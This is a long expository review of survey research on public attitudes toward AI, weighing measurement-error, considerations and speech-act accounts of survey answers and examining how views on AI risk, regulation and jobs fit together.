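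Zaller and Feldman (1992), whose theory is the basis of the considerations view, objected on similar grounds. The dispute is still open. Nepaul and Stern (2026), in *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, used the General Social Survey to break down the variation in Americans' views on immigrants and on spending for the military, welfare and the environment. Most of the variation came from brief shocks specific to each issue. The shocks could be random error, changes in what people had in mind, or differences in how people use the answer options, and the model can't distinguish among them.

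Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, got around part of this problem by looking for people whom averaging didn't help. If the questions are to blame, everyone should answer them erratically, and averaging should help everyone. Earlier researchers had sorted people by general political knowledge and found modest differences. Freeder, Lenz and Turney instead sorted them by whether they knew where the parties or candidates stood on the issues in question. People counted as knowing if they placed the more left-wing side to the left of the other in both interviews.

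In the American panel of 1972–76, people's average answers to four economic questions had a correlation of 0.88 between the two interviews among those who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four. Among those who got all four wrong or didn't know, the correlation was 0.36. Across six American and British panels, the two correlations averaged 0.82 and 0.34. Using four questions instead of one raised the correlation for the whole public by only 0.18, and hardly at all for people who didn't know the parties' positions.

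A reanalysis of the 25-question economic scale built by Ansolabehere and colleagues compared people with different levels of political knowledge. For the fifth who knew least about politics, the average correlation over time rose from 0.22 with one question to 0.52 with all 25. For the fifth who knew most, it rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Averaging raised the correlation in both groups, so single questions contained a lot of measurement error. But if the least knowledgeable fifth had opinions as stable as those of the most knowledgeable fifth, using 25 questions should have brought the two groups' correlations much closer together.

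To rule out the possibility that attentive people are just better at surveys, Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers across issues. People's answers were more stable on issues where they knew the parties' positions. But this knowledge made little difference for people who disagreed with their own party, whose answers fluctuated widely on most issues. Counting only those who knew their party's position and agreed with it, 20% to 40% of Americans had stable opinions on a typical issue.

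One good defense of the measurement-error view is that people who know where the parties stand hold more extreme views, and the same amount of error lowers the correlation between interviews less when people's real opinions are further apart. To address this, Freeder and colleagues repeated the analysis with measures that don't depend on the spread of opinions, such as how far each person moved between interviews, and found the same pattern. The evidence is mostly about economic policy, though. On a few simple or emotive issues, such as abortion, even people who didn't know the parties' positions had moderately stable views.

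In Britain, the share of people with stable economic opinions fell from about 60% in the mid-1990s to about 40% by the end of the decade, as the differences between the parties shrank. American parties have only begun to take sides on AI, so few people can have learned which position belongs to which party. If opinions about AI policy are like opinions about tax policy, most of them should be unstable. Opinions about whether machines might take one's job could still be stable if they work more like opinions about abortion.

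### Nine questions about AI

The measurement-error view calls for multi-item scales, and psychologists have built one for attitudes to AI. *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Gnambs, Stein and colleagues, 2024) presents ATTARI-WHE, a scale of nine statements, three each on work, healthcare and education. In each set of three, one statement is about what AI can do ("Artificial intelligence is helpful for learning and teaching"), one about feelings and one about what the person would choose. Everyone first reads the same definition of AI, then rates each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The scale takes about two minutes to complete.

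A May 2024 survey tested the nine statements on 1,083 people from a German online panel. For each statement, between 2.1% and 4.8% of people chose the option "cannot or do not want to answer", and 84.8% rated all nine. These refusal rates are low for a subject on which people are said to have no opinions. However, only 27% of those invited took part, and 64% of participants had qualifications for university entrance, so the sample probably leaves out many of the people most likely to have no opinion.

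The reliability was 0.76 for the three work statements, 0.78 for education, 0.83 for healthcare and 0.89 for all nine together. Applying the averaging formula in reverse to the 0.89 gives a reliability of about 0.47 for a single statement. So the 0.5 in the worked example is realistic for questions about AI, and about half the variation in answers to one such question is unrelated to the person's general attitude.

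These reliabilities measure how consistently people answer the nine statements at one sitting. Anything that shifts all nine answers that day, such as a good mood or a news story about a medical breakthrough, counts as attitude. So does a habit of agreeing, because all nine statements are favourable to AI. Gnambs and colleagues found little sign of careless or habitual answering, and they offer an 18-statement version with negative statements for researchers concerned about this. They surveyed each person only once. The 12-statement scale that theirs is based on, which has equal numbers of positive and negative statements, has a reliability of about 0.90 and a correlation of 0.80 between two sittings. Dividing the correlation by the reliability, as Achen would, gives an estimated correlation of 0.89 between people's true attitudes at the two sittings.

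The scale also shows how the simple correction can go wrong. Scores for healthcare and education correlate at 0.51, or 0.63 after correcting for the reliability of both. But statements of the same type have much the same wording in each set, so people who react to a phrase like "I have a good feeling" will react to it every time, and their errors aren't independent. When Gnambs and colleagues allowed for this overlap, the correlation between the two attitudes was only about 0.5.

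Measurement error also causes problems when researchers use an attitude to predict something else. If they use fear of AI to predict support for regulation, for example, error in the fear measure makes the link look weaker than it is. Jerzak and Jessee (2025) show in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors* that several standard corrections for this are themselves biased, sometimes by more than making no correction. They propose a correction that compares separate halves of the measurement.

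The German results are good evidence that people have real attitudes toward AI as a whole, and the 12-statement scale suggests that these attitudes last. But none of the nine statements mentions regulation, job losses or human extinction, so they can't show whether people have attitudes on those subjects.

Most polls about AI ask one question per topic, which gives researchers the total variation in answers but no way to divide it between real attitudes and measurement error. Asking the same people the question twice isn't enough. A correlation of 0.475 between the two waves could come from opinions with a true correlation of 0.95 and a question with a reliability of 0.5, or from a nearly perfect question and opinions with a true correlation of 0.5. A poll like Quinnipiac's asks many questions, but they cover different topics, such as survival, jobs and safety standards, and averaging the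 answers only makes sense if they all measure the same attitude.

Gnambs and colleagues say large surveys often ask only one to three questions on a subject because they have little time for each. Four questions on whether AI threatens human survival, two of them worded so that a worried person would disagree, would take about a minute. By the averaging formula, they would raise reliability from about 0.5 for one question to 0.8. A pollster who also asked people where the parties stand on AI could then check, as Freeder and colleagues did, whether the extra questions improve measurement for everyone or only for people who know the parties' positions.

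## The case that people answer from mixed considerations

By most estimates, measurement error makes up half or more of the variation in answers to a typical survey question. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, objected that nobody had explained what this error consists of, so the term was little more than a name for unexplained variation. They thought much of it reflects real considerations, because most people have some on both sides of most issues and different ones come to mind on different days.

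One of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted the government to spend more in May 1987 because schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted spending cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. Converse's model would treat the teacher as having no opinion, and Achen would have looked for one fixed opinion behind the two answers. Zaller and Feldman thought both answers could be sincere. The teacher probably believed both that schools needed money and that government was too big, and a question about government services could bring either belief to mind.

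### From hearing an argument to answering a question

Zaller's book of the same year describes how people take in considerations and later use them to answer questions. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on public opinion summarize the steps as receive, accept and sample.

Suppose a shop owner who dislikes government interference has the radio on while someone argues that the government should license AI developers. To receive the argument, she has to notice and understand it, which people who follow politics do far more often than people who don't.

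Then she accepts or rejects it. According to the book's rule, which the teaching notes *Zaller's RAS Model* quote, people resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. If the shop owner realises that a licence would let officials decide who may build AI, she will probably reject the argument. If all she takes in is that licences would make AI safer, she may accept it, and it joins her dislike of officials as one more consideration. (This means that people with a middling interest in politics can be the easiest to persuade, since they hear more than inattentive people and have less to object with than experts.)

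Months later, a pollster asks her about licensing. She samples her memory rather than searching all of it, and the ideas she has thought about recently come to mind most easily. She then averages across whatever came to mind. If only one idea did, she bases her answer on it alone.

People who think more about an issue should give steadier answers, because more considerations come to mind when they are asked. Say that 80% of a person's considerations favour licensing. If one comes to mind at random in each interview, her answers in two interviews will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If three come to mind and she goes with the majority, her answers will differ 19% of the time, and if five come to mind, 11%. In Zaller and Feldman's interviews, the least politically aware people made 2.3 comments on average about government services, and the most aware made 4.7. Zaller and Feldman also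 expected steadier answers on what they called "doorstep issues", which are so close to daily life that most people give them some thought.

If people answer from mixed considerations, their answers will vary around a stable average. Achen's theory predicts the same pattern, so Zaller and Feldman had to ask people what they were thinking to tell the two explanations apart.

### Asking people what came to mind

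Interviewers for the American National Election Studies phoned 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. They asked whether the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living, how many services it should provide and whether it should do more to help Black Americans. A random half answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half said what the question's main ideas brought to mind before they answered. Coders recorded which side each remark favoured.

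Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, found that almost everyone who had to stop and think about an issue made at least one relevant remark, and the average was about four per issue. On some readings of Converse, many people should have had nothing to say. The finding doesn't prove much, though, since most people can find something to say about any subject if an interviewer waits.

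The conflict between the remarks is stronger evidence. Over the two interviews, about 75% of the people who had to think before answering showed some sign of mixed feelings, such as remarks on both sides or a comment like "That's a tough question". Among those who explained their answers afterwards, 36% to 48% did, depending on the issue. The test was lenient, since one remark against a person's usual side was enough to count.

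People with mixed feelings also changed their answers more. Among those who explained themselves afterwards, people whose remarks all favored one side gave the same answer in both interviews 87% to 96% of the time. People whose remarks split evenly did so 50% to 59% of the time, which is close to chance, though only 7 to 11 people per issue were in this group. The pattern was weaker among people who had to think before answering. Surprisingly, mixed remarks within a single interview hardly predicted whether someone would switch. Most of the conflict was between people's remarks in one interview and their remarks in the other, as it was for the teacher, who seems to have considered one side at a time.

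Another respondent was torn in both interviews between the value of hard work and an obligation to help people, and she went from opposing job guarantees to supporting them. She clearly had relevant thoughts, so her answers weren't nonattitudes. She understood the question the same way each time, so its vagueness doesn't explain the switch either. Achen's defenders could reply that her attitude lies near the middle of the scale, where a tiny error can turn a no into a yes. The two theories would then differ only on whether anything predicts which answer she gives on a given day.

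People's remarks correlated with their answers at about 0.70 when they explained themselves after answering and about 0.40 when they spoke before answering. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of the gap to coding mistakes. But people who have just given an answer may also look for reasons that fit it, so 0.40 is the safer figure.

### Hopes and fears about AI

Americans have mixed feelings about AI too. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 57% of adults rated AI's risks for society as high, 25% rated its benefits as high, and 15% rated both as high. If the two ratings were unrelated, about 14% would have rated both as high (0.57 × 0.25). People who see high benefits are therefore about as likely as anyone else to see high risks, so the two ratings don't look like opposite ends of one scale.

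Pew also asked people to give their main reasons in their own words. Of the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high, 27% said AI would erode human abilities and connections, 18% mentioned misinformation, 17% losing control of AI, and 11% crime and other misuse. This group includes both a schoolteacher worried about children's curiosity and a man in his sixties who thinks society will be too slow to control the technology. Only about 10% of all adults gave loss of control as their main reason for seeing high risks.

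Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* (2026) connects people's thoughts to their answers more directly. Second Raven publishes its survey research on Substack, and its account of the study doesn't say who runs or funds it. It started from two polls of 2025 that seemed to disagree. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, by 42% to 41%. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. (Another 38% were equally concerned and excited, as Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report.)

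On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked a census-matched sample of 500 American adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos poll's statement that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, while others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or a futuristic AI unlike anything they use.

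It mattered more whether people had thought beyond themselves. About 64% had considered only what AI does for individuals, such as saving them time at work. Of these, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had also considered effects on society, most often job losses, with privacy and surveillance close behind. Of these, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Putting the two groups together gives

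$$0.64 \times 62\% + 0.36 \times 31\% \approx 51\%$$

which matches the reported 50%, allowing for rounding. Now suppose that a year of news about layoffs leads 60% of people to think of society, and that each group goes on answering as before. Then

$$0.40 \times 62\% + 0.60 \times 31\% \approx 43\%$$

and disagreement rises from 20% to 27%. Newspapers would report that Americans had soured on AI. Yet nobody need have changed their mind about what AI does for them or what it does to society. More people would simply have thought of society when they heard the question.

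This argument only works if thinking of society makes people less likely to agree. The reverse may be true, because people who already dislike AI may be quicker to bring up society, and the interviewer asked for their thoughts only after they had answered. Second Raven claims that what people were thinking of "entirely" determined the outcome, which can't be right because 31% of those who considered society still agreed. But the gap between the groups is much too large to be chance, even with only about 180 people in the smaller group.

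Other polls offer some support. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked about AI's effects "for society", and 25% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks while 36% said the reverse. That is close to the 31% and 39% among Second Raven's respondents who had thought of society, though YouGov also let people say that the two were equal or that they didn't know. In April 2025, when most Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, the workers Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed didn't expect to lose their own jobs.

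Second Raven's explanation of why Ipsos and Pew disagreed is less convincing. Its own 50–20 result was far from Ipsos's 42–41. Pew's question was about AI "in daily life", which ought to remind people of their own use, yet Pew found far more worry. The simpler explanation is that the two questions measure different things. Someone can think AI does more good than harm and still be more concerned than excited about its spread.

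People's reasons can also show that they rejected a statement about AI risk without dismissing the risk itself. The evidence here describes opinion in 2023, when chatbots were new to most people. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed 1,101 Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the 342 people who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, 22% said it wasn't a threat yet and 9% expected humans to stay in control. Some gave more than one reason.

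Many of those who disagreed were judging the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad," and some also wanted AI to be carefully monitored. Another person pointed out that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. That objection is much weaker now, so if it decided the answer, the same person might well agree today. Rethink Priorities warned, though, that people may not know the real reasons for their answers and may make up plausible ones afterwards. The same warning applies to Second Raven's interviews.

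### What would count against it

If people have reasons for both sides, a researcher can explain any answer, or any change of answer, by supposing that a matching consideration came to mind. The theory is refutable only if it predicts whose answers will change and when, which it does in some cases. It predicts that people with mixed feelings will switch more, and in 1987 they did. It also predicts that earlier questions in a survey will sway ambivalent people but not one-sided people. The survey researcher Roger Tourangeau and his colleagues found this effect among people who had mixed feelings on an issue and considered it very important. Their answers moved by 19 points on average.

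Stopping to think did not make people's answers more reliable, although on this account it should, by bringing more considerations to mind. Among the least politically aware, the correlation between May and June answers about job guarantees was 0.68 for those who answered normally and 0.45 for those who had to think first. The other two issues showed the same pattern. Thinking first did not make the most aware people's answers steadier, but their answers fit their general ideology better.

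Zaller and Feldman offered two explanations. First, interviewers had let only the people who answered normally say that they had no interest in an issue. Of the least aware people in that group, 38% gave no opinion, compared with 4% of the least aware who had to think first, so the comparison was uneven. Second, they cited experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson, in which asking people for reasons brought arguments to mind at the expense of feelings and made their answers less reliable. The second explanation may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if extra thought can either steady or unsettle people's answers, neither result counts against the theory.

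In a rival account, people don't build their answers on the spot. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued that people often update an opinion as they learn things, then remember the opinion and forget the reasons. Someone who decided in 2023 that AI was bad news may remember only that conclusion. Zaller and Feldman replied that nobody had found this happening with opinions on policy, as opposed to opinions of people, and that there are too many policy issues for anyone to keep an up-to-date opinion on them all. But they conceded that the match between people's remarks and their answers didn't prove that the remarks had caused the answers.

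Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, still considered the core model sound, but thought his earlier book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains, which are the positions people take in surveys under the influence of political leaders. It had neglected opinions that leaders can't easily shape and that people may not be able to express to a pollster, such as fear of communism or hatred of taxes. In 1963, for instance, President Kennedy believed voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, though polls didn't show them caring that much. Fear of AI could be like this, in which case answers based on the few thoughts a person has in a short interview would understate it.

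### Answers as things people do

In *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a draft from August 2025, Neblo, Minozzi and Green question an assumption shared by everyone in this dispute so far, that people answering surveys are trying to report what they think. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that people use words to do things, such as promise or greet, as well as to describe the world. Survey respondents may be supporting their party, presenting themselves as good citizens or mocking a pollster whose questions seem ridiculous. Neblo and colleagues compare Zaller's model to an arcade claw machine pulling prizes out of a jumble, because the model treats respondents as machines with no purposes of their own.

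Their clearest example comes from the 2020 election. After Republican leaders criticised voting by mail, some Republicans said in a survey that they had voted in person, although official records showed they had voted by mail. A few may have misremembered, but it is hard to see which consideration could have led the rest to misreport how they voted.

Similarly, someone might say she is "very concerned" about AI to send technology companies a message, while rarely worrying about it herself. She would probably give the same answer next year, and it would fit with her support for regulation. Such answers would help explain why so many people express alarm about AI while so few make it a priority. But researchers can assume a motive behind an answer even more easily than a consideration, so this account needs testing at least as much as Zaller's.

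Neblo and colleagues suggest ways to test whether people's survey answers reflect what they think. A pollster could tell a random half of respondents that their answers will stay private and the other half that elected representatives will see the results. Pollsters could also ask people, "What did you think we were trying to learn with that question?" If answers about AI were much the same in both groups, most people would probably be reporting what they think.

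## Whether answers on risk, regulation and jobs fit together

Answers that fit together can't prove that people are reporting what they think, because people who exaggerate their worry to send technology companies a message would probably call for regulation too. A bad fit would be more informative, since if people's answers about risk, regulation and jobs were unrelated, it would be hard to believe they had much of an opinion on any of the three.

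### What a good fit would look like

The simplest possibility is that people like or dislike AI in general and answer every question accordingly. Someone who dislikes it would call it dangerous, expect it to destroy jobs and want strict laws. A single score for how much a person likes AI would then predict most of their answers.

People might instead have separate attitudes to different parts of the subject. The illustrator might hate AI that makes pictures and be glad that her hospital uses AI to read scans. If many people are like her, answers will correlate strongly within a topic and only weakly across topics.

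The connections between people's answers may also differ from group to group. Distrust of government might go with opposing AI laws among libertarians but be unrelated to views on those laws among trade unionists. A pollster who combined the two groups would find a weak correlation that described neither.

A person can also have firm views that fit none of these patterns. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016), the political scientist David Broockman warned that researchers often place people on a left–right scale by averaging their answers, then take those in the middle for moderates. For example, a man who would ban police from using facial recognition but allow driverless trucks on every road without a special licence would land in the middle of a scale of support for AI regulation, though neither of his views is moderate. He may fear the state more than he fears machines,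 which is a reasonable principle even if few other people apply it to AI.

*Belief Network Analysis* (2017), by the sociologists Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey, studies how attitudes are connected without assuming that they form a scale. It treats each attitude as a point in a network and each correlation as a link, then looks for the most central attitude. In American survey data from 2000, this was whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. Across 44 demographic groups, some groups' beliefs were more tightly linked than others', but the same kind of identity was central in all of them. Opinions on AI may not yet have a central attitude like this.

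### One attitude to AI, or twelve

Urbina and Smirnov (2024), in *The Nature of Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Among Mass Publics*, tested whether Americans have a single attitude to AI. They analyzed over 5,000 adults' answers to more than 50 Pew survey questions from November 2021, mostly about social media algorithms, facial recognition and driverless cars. They used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together and attributes each group to one hidden attitude, called a factor.

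Urbina and Smirnov found 12 factors in Americans' answers about AI, which together accounted for about 60% of the variation. If Americans simply liked or disliked AI, one factor would account for most of what the answers had in common. Four of the factors covered facial recognition (surveillance in public, bias, policing and commercial uses). With some exceptions, the correlations between attitudes were low to moderate.

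The method partly explains why there are 12 factors. One of the two rules used to decide how many factors to keep is known to keep too many when a survey has a lot of questions. Shared wording, which inflated the correlations in Gnambs and colleagues' German scale, may also have helped turn a few questions about police cameras into a factor.

People can also have a general attitude to AI that influences their specific ones. Suppose two of the 12 attitudes correlate at 0.3, entirely because a general feeling about AI influences both equally. Each attitude then correlates with that feeling at the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55, and the feeling accounts for 30% of the variation in each. With the German correlation of about 0.5 between attitudes to AI in healthcare and in education, that share would rise to half. On those figures, a person's general feeling about AI helps predict what they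 think of any particular use, but at least half of the variation remains unexplained.

There is other evidence of a general feeling about AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports that Americans who had used a tool like ChatGPT were less concerned about AI's applications, more supportive of developing it, and more likely to think that its benefits outweigh its risks and that its effects are positive. Having used AI thus predicts all four answers in the expected direction, though using it may make people like it, or people who like it may be more likely to try it. Urbina and Smirnov's data also date from a year before ChatGPT. Second Raven found that most people now think of chatbots when a pollster mentions AI, so attitudes may have become less scattered since then.

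### Hopes predict use, fears predict regulation

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) found that people who saw larger benefits in AI were more willing to have it used, but perceived benefit did not predict their views on governing it. The researchers surveyed 3,524 American adults in April and May 2021 about AI in general and six particular uses, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and weapons. They fitted a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together after the researchers have decided which variables may influence which. In their model, values such as individualism and suspicion of technology could affect how much benefit people saw, and perceived benefit could affect support for using AI and for governing it.

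The result suggests that people can want more AI and still want it regulated, much as hardly anyone who values medicines wants to abolish the drug regulator. If people had only a general like or dislike of AI, enthusiasts would want fewer rules. The model can't establish whether seeing benefits leads people to want AI used, because the researchers ruled out the reverse in advance. Someone who already wants AI used may go looking for benefits.

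*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a national survey of Americans. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning advanced systems outright. Those who trusted AI companies, or AI itself, were less likely to support restrictions, while those who trusted the government were more likely to.

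Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found the same link with risk in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People who rated AI as high-risk agreed more strongly that it "requires regulation". So did people who knew more about AI, which counts against the view that demand for regulation comes mostly from ignorance. Left–right ideology made no difference.

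A habit of agreeing with every statement could produce that link, but it can't explain the result of Lundgren and Tallberg's second test, a conjoint experiment, because respondents chose between options and had no statements to agree with. They saw pairs of made-up regulatory proposals and said which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

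People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, or about 56% of the time versus 44%. This mild preference was about four times as large as the gap on either of the other features, and it held for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. It was stronger among people who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, a pattern that random answers would not have produced.

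So people seem to hold at least two attitudes toward AI, a hope that shapes what they want it used for and a fear that shapes what they want done about it. That fits the 2025 Pew survey, in which people who saw high benefits were about as likely as anyone else to see high risks. It would also explain how people can use AI more and more while still demanding rules for it.

### Whether some people connect the answers differently

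Averages like these could still conceal groups that think in different ways. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, looked for them with a Bayesian network, which is a map of which answers depend directly on which others. For a set of answers $X_1$ to $X_n$, the network breaks the probability of the whole set into small pieces:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid \text{the answers } X_i \text{ depends on})$$

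Suppose a German's view on AI laws depends directly only on her party and her opinion of the EU's rules. Once you know those two things, knowing her age or her fear of misinformation won't help you guess her view, even if both correlate with it.

Cremaschi and colleagues used data from telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned regulation was adequate and on how they voted. Whether they had heard of the regulation depended mostly on how interested they were and whether they had looked for information. The researchers also analysed people who saw AI as a risk separately from those who saw it as an opportunity (people who said "both" were in both groups). Ideology structured the views of the risk group more than those of the opportunity group, whose reasoning was more technocratic.

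The German finding on politics conflicts with Lundgren and Tallberg's, perhaps partly because the questions differed. A party can take a position for or against legal requirements, whereas almost everyone can agree to some extent that AI needs regulating.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*, used an algorithm to find groups among the 4,788 people who had answered all eight questions they took from a 2024 Pew survey. The questions covered concern and excitement, personal benefit, trust in AI's decisions, the demand for regulation, and confidence in government and in industry to regulate. The best model had five groups, each with its own network. Two groups made up 37.6% and 37.0% of the sample, two about 11% each, and the last 2.9%.

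The groups seem real, but differences in how they connect their answers add little to the predictions. Rafe and Das tested how well each model predicted the answers of people whose data had not been used to fit it. With one network for everyone, the average squared error was 0.675. Sorting people into five groups without any networks cut it to 0.525, and giving each group its own network cut it to 0.501. Sorting alone therefore accounted for about 86% of the improvement.

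The boundaries between groups are also uncertain, so the five groups should not be taken literally as five kinds of American. When Rafe and Das reran the analysis on resampled data, the group assignments agreed about 73% of the time, and the model found four groups on average instead of five. In a separate analysis, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 respondents to the same Pew survey by their answers to nine questions about risk and got four groups.

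### Wanting rules from a government one distrusts

In Navigator's October 2026 poll, 66% of voters wanted more regulation of AI, but only 33% put a new federal agency among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate it. So at least a third of voters wanted more regulation but did not choose a new agency. Some of them may have preferred another arm of government, but many Americans do seem to want AI regulated without trusting the people who would write the rules.

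If wanting AI regulated contradicted distrusting the government, people with little faith in government would mostly oppose regulating AI. The evidence is mixed. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of slowing AI down and of bans. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who distrusted the government wanted regulation about as much as anyone else. In Rafe and Das's analysis, demand for regulation and confidence in regulators formed a tight cluster in three of the five groups, about 60% of the sample, but not in the second-largest group.

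These findings may be more consistent than they seem. It makes sense for people to care more about who holds a power when the power is drastic. Bullock and colleagues asked about measures a government would have to force on companies, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI requires regulation.

Distrust of government can even be a reason to want more rules. Someone who expects officials to give in to AI companies could reasonably want a strict law while doubting that anyone will enforce it. People also judge government against the alternatives. Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred proposals that gave authority to government over proposals that left it with technology firms. A person can have little faith in regulators and still prefer them to companies policing themselves.

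A person who wanted the government to take control of AI but expected this to make things worse would hold contradictory views. A pollster could find out how many people hold both by asking each respondent whether they support a particular law and whether they expect it to make things worse.

### Four theories of what AI does to jobs

In Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), 71% of adults surveyed in June said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

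People are much vaguer about AI's effect on jobs when they have to explain it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, and about 66% expected AI to reduce employment. They also asked people to describe in their own words how automation and AI would affect the labour market. Only 37% wrote something pessimistic, and 30% either said they didn't know or wrote something unclassifiable. Some of the 66% evidently expected job losses without being able to say much about why.

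In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) looked for the theories people hold about AI's economic effects. In a November 2023 YouGov poll, they asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would replace workers or make them better at their jobs, and whether it would raise or lower wages, hiring and prices. They then sorted respondents using latent class analysis, a method for finding hidden groups behind patterns of answers.

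Latent class analysis works back from how often answers occur together to the groups that would produce that pattern. Suppose half the public is worried about AI and half isn't. Among the worried, 80% say that AI will cut wages and 80% that it will cut hiring. Among the rest, 20% give each answer. Even if the two answers are unrelated within each half, 34% of the whole public will give both, compared with 25% if the answers were unrelated across the whole public.

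Borwein and colleagues found four groups: Substituters, Complementers, Skeptics and Uncertains. Substituters think that AI will take people's jobs, push down wages and increase inequality. Complementers think that it will make workers more skilled and the economy larger. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) report in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* that Substituters slightly outnumbered Complementers.

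*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes the Skeptics as doubtful of AI's promised effects, which is an attitude. The summary of Magistro's next project, in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, describes them as people who "lack decisive views", which sounds much more like a nonattitude. The Skeptics and the Uncertains together may be the part of the public that Converse would have expected to find.

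A Swedish study, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), found a similar group. It divides respondents into optimists (47%), people with mixed views (42%) and a sceptical or indifferent group (11%). None of the sceptics expected AI to improve living standards, and only a third expected medical advances. People who knew a lot about AI had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, compared with people who knew less.

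Latent class analysis will find groups even where people differ only by degree, just as one could sort adults into tall, medium and short. The four groups are better evidence of belief systems because membership also predicts policy preferences and voting. Substituters are more likely to want automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers prefer policies that help people adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. In the 2023 American data, Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic.

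Limits on immigration are the odd item on the list. Someone who believes AI replaces workers might support them, reasoning that if there will be fewer jobs, fewer people should compete for them. But Republicans favour immigration limits anyway, so if Substituters are more often Republicans, some of the link may come from party rather than from beliefs about AI. That would be Converse's social learning, in which people pick up ideas as a package. The party link itself may not be very firm, since Democrats were much more likely to call AI's risks very serious in the 2026 YouGov poll.

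The groups also differ in emphasis. *The Coming AI Backlash*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the same 2023 survey, reports average support for five responses to economic disruption on a scale from 1 to 5. Retraining came first at about 4, followed by regulation, social spending, immigration limits at 3.4 and trade limits at 3.2. All five were above the midpoint, so many people must have supported both the restrictive policies and the adaptive ones. *The New Republic* reported a similar mixture from a 2026 poll commissioned by the advocacy group Working Families Power. Working-class Americans wanted a huge retraining programme, with a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI to help pay for it.

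For *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, Canadian researchers surveyed 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 of their constituents, a comparison similar to Converse's between politicians and voters. The politicians mostly saw technology as complementing workers and favoured long-term policies. Citizens were more likely to see it as replacing workers and wanted protection from short-term harm. Converse found that the public's beliefs mostly lacked the structure of politicians' beliefs, but here each group seems to base its policy preferences on a different theory of how technology affects workers.

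### Whether a changed belief changes the policy

Experiments can test Converse's idea of constraint over time directly, by changing what people believe about AI and jobs and then asking about policy.

According to Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restricting the technology through an automation tax or AI regulation. They had no effect on support for ordinary redistribution, although workers who have just watched a machine perform a core task of their job could reasonably want higher unemployment benefits.

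Observational data from Western Europe show a similar pattern. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution, and suggests that they may expect AI to raise their wages. Beliefs about AI and jobs seem to be linked to views on AI policy, but only weakly to views on taxes and benefits.

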